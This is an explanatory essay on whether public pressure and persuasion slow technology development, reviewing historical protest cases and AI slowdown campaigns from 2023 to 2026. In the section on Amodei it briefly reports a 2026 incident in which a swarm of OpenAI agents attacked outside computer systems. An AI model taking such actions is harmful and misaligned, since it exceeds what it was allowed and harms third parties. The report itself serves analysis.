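# Whether reputational pressure and persuasion change the pace of technology development

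## What is being asked, and how a change of pace would show

Reputational pressure and persuasion are two ways to try to slow a technology's development without the force of law. Scientists, campaigners, employees and rival executives have tried them on nuclear physics, genetic engineering, nuclear power and experiments in cooling the climate, and since 2023 on artificial intelligence (AI). They target developers, meaning the organisations and research groups that build the technology. Developers sometimes give way, but it is much less clear how often this delays the technology itself. A company can meet its critics' demands without slowing down, or it can lose a year while a competitor takes its place.

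AI has made this a practical question. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development, arguing that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). That September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Activists reject the idea that nobody can stop the technology. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a publication about protest movements, called that idea a bluff by companies that have bet heavily on AI.

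### From a message to a date

Public criticism can slow a field only by way of several steps:

1. A message reaches an audience, such as the developer's staff, customers, investors or fellow researchers.
2. The message changes what people in that audience believe, or leads them to impose a cost on the developer.
3. The developer changes a decision. A change in the direction the critics asked for is a concession.
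4. Rivals respond. They may slow down too, carry on as before, or hurry to take the place that the developer has left open.
5. The date at which the field reaches some capability moves, or stays where it was.

A petition with a million signatures shows that a message reached people, and a cancelled experiment shows that a developer changed a decision. Showing that the field slowed also requires knowing what rival developers did next and when the field would have reached the same point without the pressure.

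Persuasion uses argument to change what developers believe or value. Reputational pressure is public criticism that threatens a developer's standing with customers, investors, staff, peers or officials, and it can work on people who think the critics are wrong. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, makes the same distinction. It lists convincing researchers, funders and hardware makers to stop advancing AI as one course of action, and getting them to stop "even if they don't agree with you", by negotiation, payment or "public reproof", as another.

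The difference between persuasion and reputational pressure probably affects how long a concession lasts. A researcher who thinks an experiment is dangerous has a reason to avoid it even when nobody is watching, while one who only fears bad publicity does not. Law differs from both because a state can compel a developer who is neither persuaded nor worried about criticism. Campaigns often combine all three. For example, protesters may embarrass a company without changing its plans, but persuade enough voters for parliament to ban the product, and the work then stops because of the ban.

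### Three things that can slow down

"Slowing down" can refer to a release, one developer's research or a whole field. For example, a car maker might delay selling cars with longer-lasting batteries, it might slow its research on those batteries, or battery research might slow across the whole industry.

- **Release** means making a product available to outsiders. A car maker that keeps a finished model out of the showrooms for three months has delayed a release. Its engineers may spend those months on the next model.
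- **One developer's pace** is how fast its capabilities improve, whether or not it sells the results. If the car maker moves half its battery engineers to crash testing, its next battery may come a year late.
- **The frontier's pace** is how fast the most advanced version held by anyone improves. If a competitor builds the better battery on the day everybody expected it, the frontier has lost nothing and only the ranking of the companies has changed.

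The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates invention (new methods that make AI more capable) from innovation (products that use them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society). Pressure that keeps a product off the market directly affects the last three but may not affect invention. Grace, by contrast, was mostly concerned with research. Her definition of slowing down includes working more slowly in general, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until people are strongly confident that they are safe. Shifting effort could satisfy many critics even if AI as a whole kept improving as fast as before.

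Some simple arithmetic connects one developer's pace to the frontier's. Call the time by which the front developer is ahead of the next one its lead. Suppose the lead is four months, and pressure costs the front developer ten. If the rival carries on unchanged, the field reaches the capability four months late, because that is when the rival arrives. In general, when a delay of *d* months falls on a developer with a lead of *L* months, the frontier loses the smaller of the two:

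frontier delay = min(*d*, *L*)

The formula holds only if the rival does not react. If the rival also slows down, the delay grows. An effect like this on organisations that the critics did not target is called a spillover. A rival that speeds up because it sees a chance to win will shorten the delay, and could even bring the date forward.

### The date that nobody observes

The effect of pressure on a field is the difference between two dates:

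effect = actual date − counterfactual date

The counterfactual date is when the field would have reached the same capability without the pressure. If a field gets there in June 2030 and would otherwise have done so in January 2030, the pressure delayed it by five months. A negative delay means that the pressure sped the field up. The counterfactual date has to be estimated, since only the actual date can be observed.

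The effect of protest is hard to isolate because protest tends to coincide with other things that slow a technology, such as weak demand, rising costs, new regulation and accidents. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, are an example. The environmental group Friends of the Earth urged shoppers to boycott products containing them, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. But as Harrison noted in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), the chemical company DuPont had realised by the mid-1980s that global rules could create a more profitable market for substitutes, which it could make. DuPont might therefore have come to support regulation even without a boycott.

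Accidents raise a similar problem. Opponents of nuclear power often cite the Fukushima reactor disaster of 2011. The disaster may have changed the course of the technology, or it may have given people who already opposed it a memorable example. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* considers both explanations but could not separate them. Developers' motives are just as hard to determine. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. A company with commercial reasons to slow down would have done so anyway, so its critics would have had no effect on its pace.

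Technologies also stall when nobody opposes them, as Grace illustrates with penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. If there had been a campaign against mould research in 1930, a historian might well have attributed the delay to it.

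The choice of cases can also bias the evidence. People remember a campaign against a technology because something stopped, so a collection of famous cases leaves out the failures. It can show that technologies are sometimes stopped, but not how often campaigns succeed. A reader of Harrison's review pointed out an error in the opposite direction, and Harrison agreed. If protest kills a technology early, the technology may look in hindsight as if it had been doomed anyway, and then nobody counts it as a success for the protesters. Nobody has measured either error.

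### Whether valuable technologies can be refused

People come to this evidence with opposed expectations. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, and the writer Michael Bhaskar give the best-known pessimistic view in *The Coming Wave* (2023). They argue that almost every foundational technology follows a "seemingly immutable law" by which it gets cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads everywhere. They expect the same of AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), because rivalry between states, large profits and an open research culture all push them forward. They think the world is unlikely to adopt a series of moratoriums (agreed stops to a kind of work), since it is hard to see how states or companies would be "persuaded to unilaterally give up" such powers. They add that a ban would also be dangerous, because societies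 without technical progress tend to be unstable.

The historical support for this comes from general-purpose technologies, which lead to many other inventions and spread across the whole economy. Suleyman counts 24 earlier ones, according to a review published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education. The reviewer thought Suleyman's book overstated the threat and offered remedies that he admits are unrealistic.

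Suleyman still argues for containment, by which the book means controlling, limiting or if necessary closing down a technology. The first chapter ends by insisting that containment must be possible even though it does not appear to be. A summary of *The Coming Wave* by Bhaskar and Suleyman lists ten layers of a containment programme, including choke points "to buy time" and social movements to agitate. So the thesis is a forecast of what happens by default, and Suleyman says he wants nothing more than to be proved wrong.

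The thesis that all technologies spread in the long run is incomplete evidence about pace, as Harrison pointed out, because it is compatible with long delays. Suleyman's own examples include the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727, and Japan, whose rulers shut out most of the world for almost 300 years. A delay of that length would satisfy any campaigner for slower AI. But these examples give campaigners little support, because Japan's government imposed its closure, and both cases concern the use of technology in one country while others went on improving it.

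The optimistic expectation is that societies turn down valuable technologies quite often. Grace listed about ten areas where she guessed that worries about safety or ethics had drastically slowed research or use, including human cloning, nuclear energy, geoengineering and much medical research. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". She also wrote that people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure towards a technology as unlimited and any delay short of forever as worthless. In her view, real incentives and delays both have sizes that can be compared.

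Her colleagues at AI Impacts set out to do some of that comparing. Their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. An oil company that drops a profitable project because of the danger to strangers qualifies, but one that drops a project because it would lose money does not.

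Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project: solar geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and AI Impacts puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier. Several countries have blocked nuclear power or made it very expensive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds a dozen or so plausible candidates that the project has not investigated, from airships to recreational drugs. Maas, who worked on AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has compiled a longer list in a survey of restraint that developers chose alone, agreed with others or had forced on them. Maas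 calls the ratings of each restraint's strength subjective.

AI Impacts draws several lessons from Heninger's cases. Social norms can outweigh very large incentives, especially when enforceable rules back them up. Scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, because officials and the public defer to what they take to be the scientific view. Limits on use can also slow development. The cost of a new technology normally falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles, so a technology that nobody is allowed to build stays expensive and unproven, which becomes another argument against building it. This is the main way blocking a release could, over years, slow progress at the frontier. AI Impacts is very unsure how far this applies to dangerous AI, which developers may be able to advance even if outsiders use it little.

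The project's main doubt is how much incentive any single actor had to develop these technologies. A cooler planet is worth trillions of dollars to humanity, but no company could charge for it. AI Impacts says the value that any one actor could capture might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and it expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, critics of AI face a stronger incentive than the three cases suggest. The method is also limited because the project searches for technologies that somebody resisted and was not designed to measure how often resistance fails.

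Suleyman and AI Impacts disagree less than they seem to, because he is forecasting where technologies end up and they are collecting cases in which somebody held back for a time. Neither has estimated when a technology would have arrived if nobody had held back.

### Harrison's review of six protest cases

Charlie Harrison came closer to quantifying the effect of protest. Harrison wrote *Efficacy of AI Activism* during a summer research project in 2023, as a direct answer to Suleyman. *Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison for AI, because individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a few very rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. For Harrison, a better comparison would share AI's "drivers" (who builds the technology, and its scientific, strategic, commercial and public value) and people's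 reasons for restraining it, such as fear of a future catastrophe. Harrison also required comparison cases in which protest might have played a part, and defined protest broadly enough to include public advocacy.

Six technologies met the test. For each outcome, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest had added to its probability. These estimates are personal judgements, and the ranges reflect Harrison's uncertainty.

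| Technology | Outcome | Who decided | Points added by protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | End of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment | University advisory committee | 30–60 |
| Solar geoengineering | End of SPICE, a British experiment | The research team | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan disarms, early 1990s | Government | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | Sweden drops its programme, late 1960s | Government | 1–15 |
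| Nuclear weapons | President Reagan moves towards a "nuclear freeze", 1980s | US president | 20–40 |
| Nuclear weapons | Arms treaties that followed | Governments | 5–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Stricter UK climate policy, 2019 | Government | 40–70 |
| Nuclear power | German phase-out, 2011–2023 | Government | 10–30 |
| CFCs | Domestic bans, late 1970s | Governments | 5–25 |
| CFCs | Stricter international rules from 1990 | Governments | 1–10 |
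| Genetically modified crops | De facto European moratorium, late 1990s | Governments | 30–50 |

Harrison concluded that neither strategic rivalry nor corporate lobbying always wins, and that protest works best alongside experts who advise governments from within. Shocking events such as the Fukushima disaster helped most of the movements, but the campaign against genetically modified crops succeeded without one.

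Harrison acknowledged that the research behind these numbers was thin. Harrison had taken part in AI protests, tried to allow for that, and spent two to four hours on each case (elsewhere the piece says two to five). The selection also makes protest look stronger than it is, because it leaves out campaigns that achieved nothing and cases where protest may not have been the main cause. For example, Harrison excluded the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner whose funding the US Senate cut in 1971, partly because technical trouble and rising costs may have mattered more than the protesters did.

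Jobst Heitzig, commenting on the review, found a fault in how it measured the influence of protest. Harrison had first defined this influence as 100% minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without protest. If that probability was 60%, the influence would be 40 percentage points. But an outcome that happened was not necessarily certain to happen. If protest had raised the probability only from 60% to 75%, its contribution was 15 points and the rest was luck. Heitzig concluded that the figures overstated the influence of protest "by an unknown amount". Harrison accepted this and redefined the measure as the probability with protest minus the probability without it, but did not say in the reply whether any of the estimates had changed.

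Even the corrected measure is a change in the chance of an event, which still has to be converted into a delay. If protest adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a two-year halt, the expected delay is 0.2 × 2 years, or about five months, assuming the halt covers every developer able to reach the frontier. Harrison did not estimate how much time the field lost in any of the six cases.

Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, doubted that the cases apply to AI at all, because none of their industries could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and no government saw them as uniquely important to its competitiveness. Harrison replied that the stakes had been high elsewhere too. A 2010 German law extending the life of nuclear plants was worth around €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, but Germany still went ahead with the phase-out. Harrison agreed that AI might be more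 strategically important.

The third column of the table shows a bigger difficulty for anyone interested in pressure without law, because governments took nearly all of the decisions. The protesters won by changing what states did, and the states then bound the developers. Only the two geoengineering experiments were ended by the people running or advising them. The lead scientist of one, SPICE, gave a conflict of interest over a patent application as the reason. That leaves SCoPEx, which Harvard's advisory committee put on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, published a letter against it. Harrison thought universities are probably easier to influence this way than large companies that have already invested in a technology.

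## Public campaigns aimed at AI developers since 2023

Since 2023, campaigners have pressed AI developers to slow down with open letters, marches, hunger strikes and published scorecards. Companies have answered with a few safety documents and some sympathetic remarks. There is no documented case of these campaigns delaying a model's release or slowing the research behind it. Many of the campaigners have since shifted their focus from the companies to governments.

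### The call for a six-month pause

The best-known campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute was trying to slow only frontier development and did not object to other AI research or to products already on the market.

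The plan depended on every leading developer taking part, because a developer that pauses alone delays progress at the frontier by no more than its lead over the others. A pause by all of them could delay it by up to six months.

The institute eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk signed while founding his own AI company. Other signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text. The Decoder also found three DeepMind researchers on the list, so the message had reached at least some of its intended audience. Pranksters added false names before the institute tightened its checks.

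The heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all declined to sign. Hassabis later said that only the signatories would have stopped, that nobody could have monitored them, and that a useful pause would have to cover the whole world, including China. He also thought a long moratorium could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving during it and developers could leap ahead as soon as it ended. On that view, even a universal ten-year pause would delay frontier AI by less than ten years.

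No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which suggests that OpenAI, then the leading developer, might have lost little by agreeing to pause. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. When the six months ended, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead".

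By then the organisers had changed their approach. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British government's upcoming AI safety summit, and saw that process as the best chance of slowing AI down. He pointed to China, where companies need official approval for chatbots, as proof that governments can delay releases. He called the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had just obtained from AI companies "not nearly up to the task".

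Axios credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and listed worried voters, the White House commitments and faster work on regulation among the things that followed. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and GPT-4 in the same month, and either could have alarmed voters and officials on its own. The letter may also have reduced its organisers' influence over developers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused them of "virtue signaling" and said they had damaged their credibility with the people they needed to convince.

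### What the time would have been for

Amodei had a different objection from Hassabis's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that models had become a rich source of evidence about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

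The organisers, however, mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The letter proposed shared safety rules, audited by independent experts. The institute also suspected that the companies would like to pause but felt too much competitive pressure, in which case a public commitment by all of them would be a relief.

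Amodei's objection does not fully rebut this case, since companies can agree on inspection rules before they have anything dangerous to inspect. But the organisers' plan had its own weaknesses. The institute admitted that the government measures it wanted would take longer than six months. It also had no exact test for "more powerful than GPT-4" and suggested a limit on training computation as a substitute.

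Amodei now supports a slower pace, but he does not credit the campaigners with changing his mind. He instead cites AI's growing ability to build its own successors and an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. If his account is accurate, these developments persuaded him after a petition with tens of thousands of names had failed to.

### The statement against superintelligence

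In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all of humanity at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the early signatories ranged from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as in 2023.

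A laboratory could have complied with the first letter by waiting until the autumn, but to comply with the second it would have to abandon superintelligence for an unknown number of years. Nolan noted that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all pursuing it. The statement put pressure on these companies, but only governments could enact what it asked for.

The institute released a poll of American adults alongside the statement. Only 5% supported the unregulated development of advanced AI, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized the poll by saying that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who was undecided or wanted only light rules, so the 64% is the better measure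 of support for the statement.

The companies did not change course in the following months. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement AI employees signed in July 2026, had asked for much less than a prohibition. Fortune (2026) noted that it did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

### Marches and hunger strikes

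The 2023 letter also inspired a protest movement. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that year to campaign for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, describes PauseAI as a network of local groups that has mostly held small protests outside company offices. The Future of Life Institute helps fund Transformer's publisher. Protests had taken place in thirteen countries by May 2024, according to *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024).

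Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI, a more radical group than PauseAI, in 2024. According to PauseAI, they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them organise illegal protests. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other members who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of threats from a person linked to StopAI. StopAI condemned the person and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI's American branch said it had never worked with StopAI. Such threats probably weaken reputational pressure, because they give the public a reason to side with the company.

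The hunger strikes of September 2025 were peaceful and drew more attention than most marches. Reichstadter stopped eating on 1 September and sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He asked the company to stop endangering lives and to use its resources to halt the AI race through international negotiation, and he asked Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. He also left a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later Anthropic had not publicly responded, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi ended his fast on medical advice after fainting.

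Trazzi asked DeepMind for a conditional pledge to halt development if the other companies did the same. A company gives up almost nothing by making such a pledge if it expects at least one rival to refuse. In online debates about the strike, some people thought that such a small demand would be easier to win and that winning it would be a publicity success for the movement. Others replied that the condition would never be met unless governments stepped in, so the pledge would change nothing.

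In January 2026 the protesters got something close to what they wanted. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Stop The AI Race (2026), a campaign that Trazzi runs, pointed out that this had been the main request of the September protest at DeepMind. Amodei said in Davos that he too would prefer a slower pace, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

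The hunger strike probably did not produce the remark. Hassabis had objected to the 2023 letter partly because a pause would need the whole world to take part, and at Davos he accepted a pause only if it did. If his view softened at all, it was only on whether a universal pause would be worth having. He also made no promise on behalf of the company.

The marches that followed asked other chief executives to match him. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British branch and a new group called Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest specifically about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 at the peak, and reported that a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen. The newcomers had broader concerns than the founders. Many talked about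 data centres, water use and the theft of artists' work, which a pause in training frontier models would not resolve.

In San Francisco, Stop The AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI on 21 March. The organisers' event page listed 189 participants, while *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens outside Anthropic. The campaign marched again on 11 July, this time to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) put the crowd in the hundreds. The demand had hardly changed. It called on every chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan took part because of the "elegance" of this demand and would have stayed away from a general march against AI (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan, 2026). But the first march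 had not secured the commitment it asked for, and Trazzi complained that executives were only saying what they expected to do, not committing to it.

Later protests were smaller and appealed more to government. In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for government help in slowing AI down, Trazzi planned a march past both companies to City Hall, where protesters would ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a slower pace within the city. About two dozen people attended a rally outside a technology conference on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). A similar number stood outside OpenAI on 20 October during a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. They wanted Congress to act, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Both protests were on working days, while the larger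 San Francisco marches were on Saturdays, so the lower turnout may not reflect a fall in support.

Katsuyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that protesters returned to Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading. The company had gone ahead with the flotation despite earlier protests.

### Scorecards and broken promises

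Other campaigners compare companies with one another or check whether they have kept their promises. A company can usually satisfy these critics by publishing something, without slowing down. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, grades leading developers on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for keeping control of very capable systems. In both 2025 editions the best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D on plans for keeping control. A developer can improve several grades by releasing a policy it already uses internally.

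The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, which the company published that August. xAI had already promised the framework, so the criticism may have affected when the company published it more than whether it did. In its criticism, the group did not ask xAI to train its models more slowly.

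The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that such criticism may have little effect on a release. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to be open about how it tests its most advanced models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind that summer. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. People had already been using the model for five months, so the letter could at most lead to earlier and fuller reports on later models.

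This kind of pressure could delay a model's release if the company felt it had to finish the model's report first. The delay would last as long as the remaining testing and writing, and it would not necessarily slow the company's research.

### Moral stigma or political pressure

Campaigners disagree about whether shaming companies is worth trying. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that shame is powerful. He predicted that AI would provoke a moral backlash, which could slow the field more than even the strictest regulation. He expected the backlash to begin with things people already find outrageous, such as mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violent attacks. He argued that decades of films about dangerous machines had prepared the public to blame the whole technology.

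Miller thought that the resulting stigma would cut off four things that developers need:

- **Talent.** AI researchers are used to high status and have little practice at being disliked. Many could move to well-paid work in cybersecurity or computer games, and would do so if friends and family came to see their jobs as evil.
- **Money.** Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons would start to avoid AI. A large company that owned an AI laboratory would see its share price suffer.
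- **Suppliers.** Firms that provide chips, cloud computing, banking or legal services would fear guilt by association.
- **Legal permission.** Governments find it easier to ban what the public already condemns. Miller gave chemical weapons and human cloning as examples.

Only the last of these requires government action. The other three are forms of reputational pressure and could slow research itself, whereas a late safety report affects a release at most.

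Miller's readers objected that the internet and video games also caused moral outrage, yet neither disappeared. They also argued that AI has far greater profit potential than human cloning, that the computing power behind it is harder to isolate because it has uses across the economy, and that governments may come to see advanced AI as essential to national security. One sympathetic reader expected the backlash to hit the wrong target, because misuse of ordinary AI products would trigger it while the gravest dangers lay in frontier research. The mixed crowd at the London march gives this last objection some support.

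Miller answered that the benefits of human-level AI are speculative, and that the public would stop believing in them once the stigma took hold. He also said the United States was the only significant country in the race, so American companies could end it by stopping. That argument is less convincing now that Trazzi's July 2026 demand has made a pause explicitly conditional on China and Amodei's plan for pacing AI includes coordination with authoritarian governments.

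Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who leads PauseAI's international organisation, has no hope that AI companies will respond to lobbying, according to Real Media. He looks to politicians instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fournes saw the public reaction as the movement's best chance yet. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, he told supporters to spend the next few days contacting journalists and legislators, going to protests and speaking out in public. He wanted the United States to negotiate a pause treaty with China, and he wanted Britain to convene a summit on such a treaty, but he made no request to the companies.

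Fournes argues that a few rich companies gain a great deal from fast development and organise to defend it, while the people who bear the risk are numerous and scattered, so somebody has to organise them. Otherwise, he reasons, even a sympathetic politician will have little reason to support a binding international pause, which would constrain both a powerful industry and the government's own ambitions. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes therefore present the movement as a way to make other groups' work on regulation more likely to succeed. Fournes uses the word "pause" partly because he thinks a movement needs one simple demand to hold it together.

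Critics cited as a counterexample the US government's 2026 ban on Anthropic's model Fable, which came without a mass movement demanding it. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure. But he maintained that such a ban is fragile, because a later president can quickly lift it, and that a lasting international agreement needs voters' support.

Fournes also encourages whistleblowers and tries to convince the public that working in AI is antisocial, which is the stigma Miller described. But Miller expected the stigma to make researchers and investors leave of their own accord, while Fournes is relying on governments to make the companies stop.

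## How criticism becomes a cost through customers and investors

Miller expected stigma to make AI developers lose money as well as staff. Economists have worked out when such a threat should change what a company does, and their reasoning implies that a boycott large enough to change a product may be far too small to win a delay. In 2026 OpenAI rewrote part of a military contract during a consumer boycott, but the boycotters had not asked it to develop AI more slowly, and there is no sign that it did.

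### When a company gives way

Activists who think legislatures are too slow or too easily lobbied often press companies directly. Baron (2001) called this private politics in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* and attributed the activists' influence to the possibility that the public will support them.

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, reduced a campaign to an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing it. The company concedes if

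profit after conceding + reward ≥ present profit − harm

The cost of conceding is the profit that the company gives up by meeting the demand, so the company concedes when the harm and the reward together are at least as large as that cost. Activists may also fail to carry out a threat, for example because they cannot raise the money. If they have no reward to offer and can deliver a harm *h* with probability *s*, the company concedes to a demand that costs it *C* when

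*s* × *h* ≥ *C*

Rewards tend to be weak. A seal of approval needs constant auditing, and customers may ignore it. Activists can sometimes make up for this by dividing the work. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes how pressure from the Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, made the office-supplies retailer Staples more eager to work with Greenpeace.

Baron and Diermeier also asked what activists would demand if they chose as carefully as the company does. In their numerical example, the best demand is inversely proportional to the square of the company's cost per unit of change, so if that cost doubles, activists do best to ask for a quarter as much. This may be one reason so many campaigns ask companies for reports, labels and changes of supplier. Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola is typical. As Baron (2003) recounts, the company promised to stop using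 HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, in refrigeration by the 2004 Olympics, but it did not promise to sell less Coke.

### Why a delay is harder to win than a product change

The following figures are invented for illustration. An AI developer earns $10 billion a year from consumers, and a boycott would reduce that by 2%, or $200 million. The boycotters want the company to change one feature, and the change would cost $50 million. Even if the company thinks the boycott has only a 50% chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 million, so it makes the change.

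Now suppose the same boycotters ask for a six-week delay to a new model. The company has $50 billion in revenue from all its customers, and expects the delay to lose it 5% of that, or $2.5 billion. The delay costs more than twelve times as much as the boycott, so the company refuses. To win, the boycotters would have to threaten a quarter of its consumer revenue, and the company would have to be certain that they could deliver. (The comparison uses revenue in place of profit, which is fair only if both kinds of revenue are about equally profitable.)

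The result depends heavily on the assumption that the delay puts 5% of revenue at risk. If the share were only 0.4%, the delay would cost $200 million, no more than the boycott. A developer might expect a loss that small if its rivals were delaying too, since its customers would have nowhere better to go. It therefore has a commercial reason to make its pledge to delay conditional on rivals doing the same.

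Customers of AI companies seem quick to leave. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of card payments by 174 million American consumers, in which the four providers studied, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each kept between 20% and 45% of their subscribers for a year. Consumers increasingly saw the services as close substitutes, and switching rose sharply around major model releases. Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that this gives rivals a chance to win subscribers. A developer that holds back a model can therefore expect to lose some subscribers to whoever releases one in the meantime.

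Weak loyalty also makes a boycott easier, because a subscriber who objects to one company can get much the same service from another. Weak loyalty therefore raises both sides of the inequality, and nobody has measured which side it raises more. The card data also leave out much of the business market, where contracts may keep customers longer.

### Which companies activists choose

Baron and Diermeier argue that a good target is a company that activists can harm with few resources, that can change at low cost and that is likely to respond. Consumer brands fit best, because a driver can avoid one brand of petrol much more easily than give up petrol altogether. Industrial firms don't sell directly to consumers, so activists often target the firms' customers instead. When the Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old forests, it began with retailers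 that sold wood and paper, including Home Depot. Another retailer, Lowe's, agreed to the group's demands before the group had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade gave in once it faced losing part of its market. European food retailers were in a similar position in the dispute over genetically modified crops.

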